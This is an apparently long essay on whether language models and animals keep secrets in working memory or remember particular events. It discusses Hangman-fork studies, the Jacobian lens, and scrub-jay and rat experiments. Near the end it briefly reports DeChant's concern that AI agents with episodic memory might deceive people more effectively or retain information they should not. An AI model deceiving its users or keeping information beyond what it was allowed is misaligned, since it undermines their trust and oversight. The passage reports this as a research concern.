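The rule allows people to favour some numbers. For someone who picks 7 half of the time and 3 the other half, those two numbers each have a probability of 0.5 and the other eight have a probability of zero.

Eleven of the 17 models had a sum below 0.05, because they answered "no" almost every time, whatever the number. (The paper lists a sum of −0.005 for o1-mini, which is impossible and presumably a misprint.) These models either did not pick a number or did not answer honestly. But the instructions told them not to say the number, and a truthful "yes" would reveal it, so a model that had picked a number could also score zero by answering "no" to keep it secret. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by telling the model to confirm a correct guess.

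The version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came much closer to one. The table counts its "yes" answers in the 200 conversations about each number:

| Number asked about | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers out of 200 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

Dividing the total by 200 gives a sum of 1.085, of which 0.605 comes from the number 7. The standard error is about 0.06, so the true value could be exactly one. A player who often chooses 7 could produce these figures, but so could a model that has no number and treats each question as new, answering "yes" to 7 about 60% of the time because people often pick 7. A program that answers "yes" to a random tenth of all questions also has an expected sum of one. A sum near one is therefore necessary but far from sufficient to show that a model has a fixed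 number.

The test can't separate these cases because each conversation includes only one question. A better design is to copy the conversation just after the model claims to have a number, and ask about a different number in each copy. A player with a fixed number would say "yes" in exactly one of the ten copies. If GPT-4o answered independently in each copy at the rates in the table, it would say "yes" in exactly one copy only about 49% of the time, in none about 24% of the time, and in more than one about 27% of the time.

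Changing the range also shows that this was a coincidence. The sum should be one for any range, but GPT-4o's was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, 1.6 for 1 to 5 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models estimate how likely a guess is to be right, which would explain why they nearly always say "no" when the range is large.

### Contradictions in a longer game

In the yes-no game, the model claims to have an object in mind and answers up to 250 questions such as "Is it heavier than a bicycle?" Huang and colleagues ranked 60 objects by volume, length, weight, density and hardness, and stopped the game once no object could fit all of the model's answers, for example if it had said that its object was heavier than a bicycle and lighter than a spoon.

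A player with an object in mind needs only one comparison per question, so the length of the game shouldn't matter much, whereas a player without one has to check each answer against all the earlier ones. Over 200 games, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself every time, after an average of 41.43 questions. GPT-4o averaged 74.55 questions before a contradiction and completed 13.5% of its games without one.

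Huang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o two kinds of help:

| Help | Mean questions before a contradiction | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| The correct rankings | 55.34 | 3% |
| The object, restated at every step | 68.33 | 21% |
| Both | 87.81 | 27.5% |

They conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the object in mind, but their own figures make this doubtful. With both kinds of help, GPT-4o had the object and the rankings in front of it and still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Many of these contradictions must have another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons or confusion from the long list of earlier questions. Success wouldn't show much either, because a model can stay consistent by carefully rereading its earlier answers, without ever having chosen an object.

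Their remaining test adapts a magic trick. The model silently picks four numbers, say 2, 7, 4 and 9, and repeats them to make 2, 7, 4, 9, 2, 7, 4, 9. It moves the first number to the end, which gives 7, 4, 9, 2, 7, 4, 9, 2, and then moves the first three somewhere into the middle. The list now begins and ends with 2. The model sets the first 2 aside and goes through several more steps that eliminate every remaining number except the 2 at the end. It then names the number it set aside and the number that remains, and passes if they match.

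Without written reasoning, the models passed between 0% and 26% of the time, and GPT-4.1 often refused because it had no numbers to work with. Reasoning models passed between 36% and 100% of the time. Their earlier replies had a fixed wording that contained no numbers, so they probably made up the numbers in the reasoning trace at the end and worked through the steps then. Passing therefore doesn't show that they had kept four numbers since the first turn. A model can also pass by giving the number it picks most often both times, and two-thirds of o1-mini's passes involved a 7. The pass rates should therefore be compared with how often two separate guesses from the same model would agree.

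### Hangman in copied conversations

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model sticks to one secret word. The model hosted games of Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. After four turns, the experimenters copied, or "forked", the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether its word was a particular candidate. The candidates were the revealed word and four other words that fitted the clues so far.

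Suppose the board shows "_ _ a _ _ t" and the model reveals "planet". "Claret" also fits, provided that the player has not yet guessed a letter that rules it out. The experimenters sorted the results into five types:

| Result | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Self-consistent | The model confirms "planet" and rejects the other four words |
| Leakage | The word "planet" had already appeared in the conversation |
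| Over-confirmation | The model confirms both "planet" and "claret" |
| State substitution | The model rejects "planet" but confirms "claret" |
| All denial | The model rejects all five words |

In a medical version of the test, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms. If the model kept changing the illness, the student would learn false patterns and might not notice.

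The experimenters tested four open reasoning models, GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 and 235 billion. They ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of agent. The plain agent lost its reasoning trace after every turn. Four other agents used existing memory systems that save facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. Another kept all its reasoning traces in the context window. The experimenters also built agents with a private notes file, which the user could not see and the software copied into the window at each turn. The table gives the range of self-consistent games across the four models, and for private notes it covers the simplest version, where each update replaces the whole file:

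| Agent | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Retrieval from saved conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All reasoning traces kept | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, updated after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Guessing gives a useful baseline. If a model confirms each of the five words independently with probability $p$, its chance of confirming only the revealed word is

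$$p(1-p)^4$$

This is at most about 8%, when $p$ is 0.2. The plain agents' Hangman scores are close to that, considering that each comes from only 50 games.

The retrieval systems failed because they save what appears in the conversation, and the secret word never appeared there. Mem0, for example, stored notes such as "Wants to guess letter 'h'". The private notes of a successful agent contained the word "planet", the letters guessed so far and the number of lives left. Such notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning traces.

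Updating the notes after every turn worked better than letting the model decide whether to update them, because it could fail to write the word down. But notes don't help an agent that reveals its secret. Qwen3 32B scored 18% on the hidden-illness task with notes and 16% with its full traces, and its plain version often named the illness during the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training models to be open and helpful causes this, but they didn't test it.

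### What the impossibility proof covers

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that plain chat agents cannot do this kind of task. They claim that no agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation can guarantee that it will meet two requirements at once. The conversation must leave at least two secrets possible until the rules of the game settle the answer, and every reply must be correct for one fixed secret.

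Suppose the board shows "_ _ a _ _ t", so that "planet" and "claret" are both possible, and the player asks whether the word contains an n. The agent must say "yes" with probability 1 if the secret is "planet" and with probability 0 if it is "claret". But the text is the same in both cases, so the agent has a single probability of saying "yes", which can't be both 1 and 0.

This is correct for an agent that might hold either secret behind the same text, but it doesn't cover a model whose weights always yield "planet". That model correctly answers "yes" when asked about the letter n, and it never needs to give the reply that "claret" would require, because "claret" is never its secret. A player who sees only the board still can't tell which word it is. The model meets both requirements, since under the formal definition the replies need only fit some fixed secret. The theorem as stated is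 therefore too broad and needs the further condition that the secret can vary while the text stays the same.

A model without hidden state could even vary its secret by working it out from the text each time. For example, it could use "planet" if its first reply began with "Great" and "claret" if it began with "Sure". The software draws that first word at random and leaves it in the conversation, where it works as a code that the player doesn't know. The proof rules out only a choice that leaves no mark on the text and still affects later answers.

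The models in the study had strong favourites. When asked to reveal its secret, GPT-OSS 120B most often named "planet" in Hangman and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in the medical game. Favourites may explain why its plain version was self-consistent in 26% of the medical games, well above what independent guessing could achieve. They may also have contributed to its score of 50% with Mem0. Its favourite word helped much less in Hangman, where the plain version scored only 12%, mostly because it confirmed other words as well.

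A tester who wants evidence of hidden state should repeat the game many times with identical text and record the secret each time. If the model always reveals "planet", this shows only that it can derive the same word again. Strong evidence would be conversations with identical visible text but different secrets, with the model keeping to the same secret throughout each one. An ordinary chat model can't produce that result, and any system that does must be storing something out of view.

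### What a failure shows

A plain chat agent could fail at Hangman because the model lacks working memory, because it has no private notes, or because the software discards its reasoning between turns. The experiment used the same weights throughout, which helps to separate these explanations. Qwen3 235B was self-consistent in 12% of Hangman games as a plain agent, 98% with its reasoning traces and 100% with notes updated after every turn. The plain agent therefore failed mainly because the software did not show the model its secret again on later turns.

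A model that succeeds by using notes hasn't demonstrated working memory, just as a person who wrote down the items in an N-back test wouldn't have. (Whether such notes count as the system's own memory is a separate question.) Both failure and success are therefore weak evidence of how the model itself holds information, and a report should state which text the model could see at each turn.

Baldelli and colleagues found the same problem in commercial chatbots on 25 November 2025, when they played one game each with ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5). All three chatbots said they had a word and answered a question about the letter A, but when asked directly, they said that no word was written down. Gemini's reasoning summaries showed its word changing from "galaxy" in the first turn to "jungle" in the next, when it answered that there was no A.

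A more capable model doesn't solve this by itself, because it can't reread a word that the software has deleted. But a company can start keeping reasoning traces without changing the model, so results from the November 2025 games may not apply to a product in 2026. The tester should record the date and check the documentation for the exact product and settings, since the chat window and the programming interface of the same model may differ.

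She can also check for herself by asking the model to pick a random ten-digit number during its first reply, without showing it, and to reveal it in the next turn. She then returns to the same point several times and asks for the number again. If the numbers differ, the product has probably not kept the choice. If they agree, she starts new conversations and looks for ones where the first reply has the same wording. Getting the same number in all of them suggests that the model tends to give that number. If each conversation has a different number that stays the same whenever she asks again, this suggests that the product kept a trace or a note. The range needs to be large, since a model asked for a number from 1 to 10 may say 7 every time.

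### Content that a model uses without writing it

A model that cannot keep a fresh secret between turns may still use information that it never writes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such information in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. To find these patterns, they measured how a tiny change in activity at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

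$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at position $t$ in layer $\ell$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Averaging favours patterns that generally prepare the model to use a word over patterns that do so in only one text. The method, called the Jacobian lens, gives a ranked list of words for each position and layer.

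In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in several layers, although the model wrote nothing about fruit. When they told it to work out $3^2-2$ while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

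A word could appear in the lens without affecting the answer, so the experimenters also changed the patterns. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal. The lens showed "spider", and when the experimenters swapped that pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

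They also removed the ten strongest patterns at each position across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when the range was widest. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

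These findings count against Huang and colleagues' strongest conclusion from the magic trick, that a model does not calculate the steps in its hidden layers. For $(4+17)\times 2+7$, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. This calculation is much shorter than the trick, and the model is different, but it did work through a sequence of steps without writing them down. The hidden-state tests show that a fresh choice doesn't survive between turns, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens while the model computes a token.

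In one experiment that closely resembles the guessing game, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "soccer", and replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby". But the model named the sport straight away, so the pattern may have been little more than the answer it was about to give.

Another experiment comes closer to a test of memory. The experimenters told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity, and they added the pattern for "lightning" while it read the message. They then wrote the start of its reply, a claim to have detected a thought, and let the model continue. They repeated this with different concepts, and in most trials the model named the planted one. The word was nowhere in the text, so the reply must have drawn on activity at earlier positions.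 That activity is hidden state in a sense, although the experimenters put it there. If the software had deleted the saved keys and values and rebuilt them from the text without the added pattern, the information about "lightning" would have been lost.

A tester with access to a model's internals could combine the two kinds of experiment. She would ask the model to think of a number, look for a number in its activity as it replies that it has one, and replace, say, 7 with 4 at that point only. If the model then confirmed 4 and rejected 7 in the next turn, it would be using a choice it had already made. The choice would still be the same in every conversation with the same text, so it would not be the fresh secret that the proof rules out. But this result would be much better evidence of a maintained choice than a sum near one.

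The evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, and the lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name. In an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache describe several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the research changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it does not replace replication by other laboratories. Anthropic reports in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that it has released code for the method and a demonstration on open models, which should make replication easier.

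Anthropic also states that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything. The important question for Nieder's argument from working memory is how closely this unwritten content resembles the human store. The unwritten content is limited, typically to about 25 patterns active at once, but several patterns can belong to one idea, so the figure isn't comparable to the three to five chunks that people can hold. The larger difference is that the model can use attention to retrieve its internal activity from any earlier position in the context, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. Nieder's argument depends on human working memory keeping information active, which the model therefore has much less need to do.

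## Testing memory for particular events in animals and AI systems

A scrub jay that hides a worm on Monday may come back for it on Saturday, long after any working memory of the hiding place has gone. The bird must have a longer-lasting memory, but it may have learned only that food tends to turn up in that corner, without remembering what happened on Monday. Tests of episodic-like memory try to show that an animal remembers a single event, including what happened, where it happened and how long ago. The best-known test, which Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998, relied on scrub jays' habit of storing food and used a food that rots.

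### The scrub-jay experiment

Scrub jays are North American relatives of crows. They prefer wax worms, the larvae of a moth, to peanuts as long as the worms are fresh. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, notes that people had raised these jays by hand, so the experimenters could control what each bird knew about decay. The experiment had four stages:

1. In at least four pairs of practice trials, a jay stored both foods and got them back either 4 or 124 hours later. After 124 hours, the worms had rotted.
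2. The jay then received one of the foods and a tray of sand for 15 minutes. A clear cover blocked half of the tray, so all the food went into the other half. Lego bricks around each tray made it look different from every other tray.
3. After 120 hours, the jay received the other food and could use only the other half of the tray.
4. Four hours later, the jay could search both halves. On test trials, the experimenters had taken out all the food and replaced the sand, so the jay could not find its stores by sight or smell.

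| Trial | Stored first | Stored 120 hours later | Worms at the time of the search | Predicted first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-hour | Peanuts | Worms | 4 hours old and fresh | Worm side |
| 124-hour | Worms | Peanuts | 124 hours old and rotten | Peanut side |

Five jays in the main group stored both foods on the test trials. Four of them searched the worm side first on the 4-hour trial, and all five searched the peanut side first on the 124-hour trial.

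A jay might switch to peanuts because it forgets worm locations faster. To check this, Clayton and Dickinson gave a second group the same schedule but replaced the old worms with fresh ones during training, so these birds never learned that worms rot. All of them searched the worm side first on both test trials, so they still remembered where the worms were after 124 hours. The main group had therefore probably avoided the worms because the worms were old.

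Another weakness of the schedule is that the side the jay had used more recently was correct on both trials, so a bird that always chose that side would produce the predicted switch without knowing how old the worms were. The second group shows that jays don't do this naturally, but the main group could have learned to in training. According to *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025), Clayton and Dickinson ruled out this kind of explanation in a later experiment.

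Worsfold and colleagues also ran a new version that avoids the problem. Their jays stored worms and pine nuts one straight after the other, then waited either 4 or 76 hours, so they could not find the better food just by choosing the more recent store. They also added two trays in which the birds had stored nothing, because with only two places to search, a bird that avoids one has to choose the other, whether or not it remembers what is there.

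The results were much less clear than in 1998. Only four of the 11 birds completed both tests. All four went to the worm tray first after the short delay, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. After the long delay, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to trays they had never used. Four more birds completed only the long-delay test. Of the eight birds that completed that test, two went first to the worms, three to the nuts and three to unused trays, which looks more like forgetting than a switch to nuts. Over the whole search after the long delay, the birds favoured the nut tray on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Worsfold and colleagues think their data increase confidence in the earlier findings. The data support a preference for fresh worms fairly well, but the evidence that the jays switched to the other food still comes mainly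 from the older experiments.

### Content, structure and flexibility

Clayton, Bussey and Dickinson (2003), in *Can animals recall the past and plan for the future?*, describe the jays' memories as integrated, flexible and specific to one trial. Researchers now usually state three criteria for episodic-like memory:

- **Content:** the animal remembers what happened, where and when, on the basis of a specific past event.
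- **Structure:** it remembers these as parts of one event, so that it can tell apart two events that share some of them.
- **Flexibility:** it can use the memory in ways that were not fixed when the event took place.

The structure criterion matters when events overlap. If a jay stores worms in the same tray on Monday and on Friday, only the time distinguishes the two events. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review of research on crows and their relatives, explains that a bird with separate records of "worms", "this tray" and "Monday" could not tell which records belong together.

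An experimenter can test for structure by asking about two features of the same event. Suppose a pigeon correctly identifies a shape on 80% of trials and its location on 80%. If the two memories are independent, it should get both right on

$$0.8\times 0.8=64\%$$

of trials. If it either remembers the whole event or none of it, the figure should be closer to 80%. (A pigeon that pays attention on some trials and not on others would also score above 64%, so the experimenter has to allow for lapses.) In a real experiment of this kind, which Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, describes, pigeons learned to answer questions about what, where and how long ago, but their answers to successive questions did not fit an integrated memory. Other experiments have found integration in rats, scrub jays and monkeys.

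To test whether jays' memory is flexible, experimenters let them store food and only afterwards find out that it rots faster or slower than they had thought. *Why might animals remember?* reports that the jays changed where they searched accordingly. They could not have chosen the right place to search when they stored the food, because they did not yet know how fast it would rot. Jays can also learn to look for worms after a long delay but not a short one, which is hard to explain by forgetting.

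### Ways to pass without remembering the event

People know where and when they were born without remembering it. Zentall argues from similar cases that knowing what happened, where and when is not enough for episodic memory. He adds that it isn't necessary either, since a person may vividly remember meeting someone without knowing when or where.

A jay could know that there are worms on the left and that they are now too old without remembering hiding them, just as someone can read the date on a carton of milk and pour the milk away without thinking back to the day she bought it. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Episodic Memory in Animals*, discuss Hoerl and McCormack's proposal that jays have a system for keeping their picture of the world up to date. The system would track how much time has passed and change "fresh worms there" to "rotten worms there" without representing the past. In 2023,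 Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built computer models of jays that reproduce much of their behaviour by combining learned associations with memories that include a measure of their own age.

Some tests require even less. In one experiment that Zentall describes, rats found chocolate in one arm of a radial maze, and the experimenters later put more there only if the trial took place in the morning. The rats went back to that arm more often in the morning. They had to remember where the chocolate was that day, but for the "when" they needed only a rule about mornings and a sense of the time of day. According to Boyle and Brown, honeybees' memory for "when" may also be limited to the time of day. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that chimpanzees failed a what-where-when test but still found rewards, because they had associated certain locations with food. Counting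 only the rewards would have overestimated their memory.

Repeated training creates a further problem because it teaches the animal to expect a test. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* points out that the animal can then choose its future action during the event and remember only that action, just as a crow that sees a red sample can decide to "peck red" and remember only that. This problem applies less to the jays, which could not know when they stored food whether they would return in 4 hours or 124, though they could still learn which details mattered.

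### Questions the animal could not expect

Zentall regards an unexpected question about a detail of a past event as a better test of episodic memory than testing whether an animal remembers what happened, where and when. For example, you can usually say what you had for dinner last night, although you made no effort to memorise it, and you may also recall who was there and what you did beforehand. It is difficult to ask an animal an unexpected question because the animal has to be trained to answer.

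Zhou, Hohmann and Crystal (2012), in *Rats answer an unexpected question after incidental encoding*, solved this by training rats on two tasks separately. One was a foraging task in five arms of an eight-armed maze. A rat ate the food in three open arms and later found more in the other two. The second task used the remaining three arms, which formed a T. The rat looked for food in the stem and then turned left or right. For example, if it had found food, there was more on the left, and if it had found none, there was food on the right. The turn in effect answered the question "Did you just find food?"

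The experimenters then combined the tasks for the first time. A rat visited the three foraging arms, which either held food as usual or were empty. It then faced the choice between left and right instead of continuing to forage. Each rat had one such trial with food and one without. The rats chose correctly significantly more often than chance, picking the side that matched what they had found. They had no reason to prepare for this choice while foraging.

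A simpler explanation is that a rat that has just eaten can still taste the food. If it has learned to turn left when it has that taste, it can answer without remembering the meal. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they temporarily switched off part of the hippocampus with a local anaesthetic, the rats could still answer the expected question in the T but not the unexpected one. A lingering taste should have helped equally with both. The anaesthetic might instead have stopped the rats from applying a rule learned in one task to another, so the result is good evidence that the two questions rely on different processes, but it doesn't show conclusively which process the rats use for the unexpected question.

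In earlier experiments that Zentall describes, pigeons faced similar questions, such as whether they had just eaten or which side they had just pecked. The pigeons were right on about 62% to 71% of the unexpected trials, where guessing would give 50%. They scored over 80% when food had arrived after a signal that normally meant no food. But the questions came within moments of the event, so the pigeons could have answered from working memory alone.

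*Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* describes a later experiment with rats, led by Cassandra Sheridan, that used a longer delay and a harder question. The rats learned to sniff a series of odours and then pick out the one that had come third from last. Because the length of the series varied, they could not tell which odour this would be until the series ended. Separately, they foraged in a maze that had no added odours. Then, on one occasion, the food in the maze had scented lids, and afterwards the experimenters offered each rat two of the scents. All the rats chose the one that had been third from last, and they did about as well when the experimenters repeated this with a 15-minute delay. Zentall considers this the best evidence so far, because the rat seems to have to go back over the sequence to find the answer.

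But the rats had practised keeping track of odours, and may have started doing so as soon as they smelled any in the maze. Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal (2024), in *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat*, repeated the test with odours the rats had never smelled before, and the rats still answered correctly. The researchers conclude that the rats had not automatically stored the odours for a coming test. The result shows that the rats were not reacting to familiar training odours, but a rat with a general habit of tracking smells would track new ones too. In five newer experiments, which Indiana University described in 2026, rats learned which sequence of scents belonged to which setting, even when one sequence came straight after the other, before any test.

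An experimenter can ask an animal an unexpected question only once or twice before the animal starts to expect it, so the evidence has to come from many animals with one answer each. If each animal chooses between two options, five animals will all be right by chance once in 32 experiments, and ten animals about once in 1,000.

### Recent work on jays and cuttlefish

*Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* (Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton, 2024) describes an unexpected memory test given to seven birds. The jays first watched an experimenter hide a mealworm under one of four identical cups and learned to pull a string on that cup to get it. They needed to remember only the cup's position.

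In the test, each cup had a different marking, such as a coloured shape. A jay watched the experimenter put five mealworms under one cup and then had to leave for ten minutes. Meanwhile, the experimenter took out the worms, moved the cups to another part of the compartment and shuffled them, so the jay could succeed only if it remembered what the cup had looked like. Over 20 trials, the birds chose correctly significantly more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

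The markings were also on the cups during at least five warm-up trials, so the jays had time to notice them. Davies and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they swapped the cups out of sight just before the jay chose. The birds kept going to the old position and did not learn to use the markings in five trials. Davies and colleagues take this as a sign that the birds had not been deliberately memorising the markings, but the result shows only that the jays relied on position when a cup still stood there. A jay could also have quickly associated a blue shape with a large helping of worms and chosen that shape later without recalling how the worms got there. The test shows that jays retain details they did not need at the time, but it doesn't establish that they retrieve those details as part of an event.

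Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, the structure that episodic memory depends on in people. Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, compared six younger animals with six near the end of their lives. One task required only a general rule, that the place where food appears depends on the time of day. The other required memory of what, where and when. In people, memory for events declines with age while general knowledge holds up fairly well, but the old cuttlefish showed no such loss of memory for events. Their memory for events may serve the same function as people's but rely on a different mechanism.

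Cuttlefish can remember whether they saw or smelled an item earlier, according to *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*. In *False memories in cuttlefish*, Poncet, Billard and colleagues (2024) tested whether cuttlefish would mix up events that had overlapping features. The results suggest that they formed false visual memories but not false memories of smells. People often make such errors because they rebuild an event from stored parts each time they recall it, and Poncet and colleagues think that cuttlefish may do something similar. Wrong answers can therefore help distinguish a subject that recombines parts of two real events from one that has forgotten.

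### The objection that animals do not relive the past

By Tulving's later definition, which requires the experience of mentally travelling back to an event, none of these experiments shows that an animal has episodic memory. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued in a similar way that jays may know what they stored without remembering storing it. Suddendorf also thinks that the purpose of episodic memory is to help plan for the future, and he doubts that animals can plan in the relevant way. (Some experiments suggest that jays and ravens do prepare for later needs.)

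Boyle and Brown question both premises of the argument from experience, which are that episodic memory requires a feeling of re-experiencing the past and that nobody can demonstrate this feeling in an animal. On the first, Tulving gave conflicting accounts of the feeling and little evidence that episodic memory requires it, and his followers still disagree about what it is. On the second, Boyle has argued elsewhere that re-experiencing has several components that experimenters can look for separately, such as representing how an event was laid out in space and how it unfolded in time. Finding these components wouldn't rule out that the animal feels nothing, but experimenters can't rule this out for other people either, and psychologists still study human memory.

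This reply works better against the claim that science can't address the question than against the view that the answer is no. An animal could represent the order of events in detail without any feeling of reliving them. Inferring the feeling from the components requires assuming that the two occur together in animals as they do in people. There is some evidence that they do in people. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* cites an experiment in which people used full episodic memory to solve what-where-when tasks modelled on the animal ones.

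Other sceptics accept that animals remember events but think human episodic memory is different in kind, because it takes the form of a story or comes with a feeling of remembering. Boyle and Brown compare memory to hearts, which have two chambers in fish and four in mammals but are hearts in both. Whether a jay's memory is a variant of episodic memory or something else depends on which differences matter, and researchers haven't agreed on how to decide which ones do. The claim that jays have "semantic memory" instead is also ambiguous. *Kinds of Semantic Memory Across Kinds of Mind*, a 2026 conference abstract, finds that the term covers seven different things, some of which depend on language.

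Evidence from the brain may help more than further arguments about definitions. Boyle and Brown describe recordings from the hippocampus of chickadees, small birds that also store food. Each time a bird stored an item, the recordings showed a distinct pattern of activity, like a barcode. The pattern came back shortly before the bird retrieved that item, but not when it merely visited the place. This suggests that the bird keeps a record of the particular event and not just of the location, which sceptics who favour an explanation based on general knowledge would not predict. The recordings don't show what, if anything, the bird experiences, and Lea's concern about animals that relive old injuries depends on that.

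### A spreadsheet that passes the jay's test

The authors of a simulated cuttlefish have already applied the jay criteria to an artificial system. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* treats what, where and when as a general behavioural criterion that isn't specific to humans. The difficulty with this is how little an artificial system needs in order to meet it. The following table could be part of a spreadsheet:

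| What | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| Worms | Left | 1 March, 09:00 |
| Peanuts | Right | 6 March, 09:00 |

A short program could discard any food that is past its shelf life and choose the favourite from what remains. At 13:00 on 6 March, the worms are 124 hours old, so it chooses the right side. The program easily meets the content criterion, because the table has a column for each part of an event, and the structure criterion, because each row keeps the parts of one event together. It is also flexible, since it chooses the left side if someone changes the shelf life of worms to 200 hours after both foods are in the table.

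Almost nobody would say that the spreadsheet remembers 1 March as a person might. The criteria were useful for jays because the simpler mechanisms already known in animals, such as habit and familiarity, could not easily meet them. In a computer, a dated record is one of the simplest mechanisms available, so under the narrow version of Morgan's canon, a tester has to rule it out as the explanation before claiming anything more.

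An unexpected question is a useful control only when the subject stores some details of an event and loses others. A camera in the jays' room would have recorded even the details nobody thought important, such as the colour of every cup and the experimenter's shoes, so it would not matter whether a question about them was expected.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, defines episodic memory more narrowly for AI, as memory of events that a system took part in after its release. This excludes newly acquired facts. He notes that Tulving's definition casts doubt on whether a machine could have such memories, but that the definition in terms of what, where and when allows for them. He is concerned with what agents could do with these memories. They might plan better, but they might also deceive people more effectively or retain information they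 should not have. These effects would not depend on whether the agent relives the events.

### Events in the weights, the context window and the notes

A chatbot can say that Apollo 11 landed in the Sea of Tranquility on 20 July 1969. This answer comes from its weights. It is like a person's knowledge of her own birth, which she has learned about but does not remember, except that the chatbot was not present at the event. A conversation does not normally change the weights, so they can't contain a record of last week's conversation unless the developer has since trained the model on it.

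Training could in principle leave a trace of a single event. To test this, a developer could invent 400 events, such as "Ilse Brandt repaired a blue kayak in Tromsø on 9 May", pick 200 at random, and include each of them exactly once in the training text. The other 200 would show how often the model gets such details right without having seen them. If it later gets details right for 12% of the trained events and 2% of the others, a single exposure accounts for the extra ten percentage points. The developer would have to make sure that the training text contained no other copies or paraphrases of the events, since models learn most facts through repetition. A high score would show only that the model had learned facts from one reading. To show memory of the reading itself, the model would also have to give correct details of that occasion, such as which texts came just before.

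Text in the context window raises a different problem, because it may not show when things happened. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I've put the fish on the counter", and later asks, "Is it still safe to eat?" If the software adds no clock times to the conversation, the model receives the same text whether the user waited ten minutes or two days. If the software does add the times, the model only needs to subtract one from the other. The jays' task is therefore either impossible for the model or simple arithmetic, so it doesn't test memory in either case.

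A harder and more useful test asks a model about many similar events in a long text. A tester could write a fictional diary in which people, places and dates recur in different combinations, then ask for everything Vera did at the harbour. The diary should be new, so that the model can't answer from its weights. It should also include events that share only some features, such as Vera at the market and Tom at the harbour, because a model may find the right names but combine them wrongly. Such errors are quite likely, since the models Wang and Sun tested mostly failed by giving an outdated value for the right category.

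The score should penalise both missing events and invented ones. Suppose Vera was at the harbour four times, and the model lists three events, of which two are correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 2/3, and its recall, the share of the true events that it found, is 1/2. Researchers often combine them as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}}{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}}\approx 0.57$$

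Questions about order need another control. A model asked whether a wedding or a divorce came first can guess the answer without reading the diary. The tester should therefore ask the same questions without the text and subtract that score. A good score on both kinds of question would show that the model can find and combine events in a document, as a historian does with someone else's diary. It would not show whether the model can remember events from its own past.

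DeChant doubts that developers can solve the problem by giving an agent its whole history to read. Processing it all before every action would be very inefficient, the history of an agent that runs for decades would exceed almost any context window, and models have tended to perform worse on very long texts. Agents therefore keep selected notes or summaries outside the model. Some of what happened is lost, which makes them a little more like animals.

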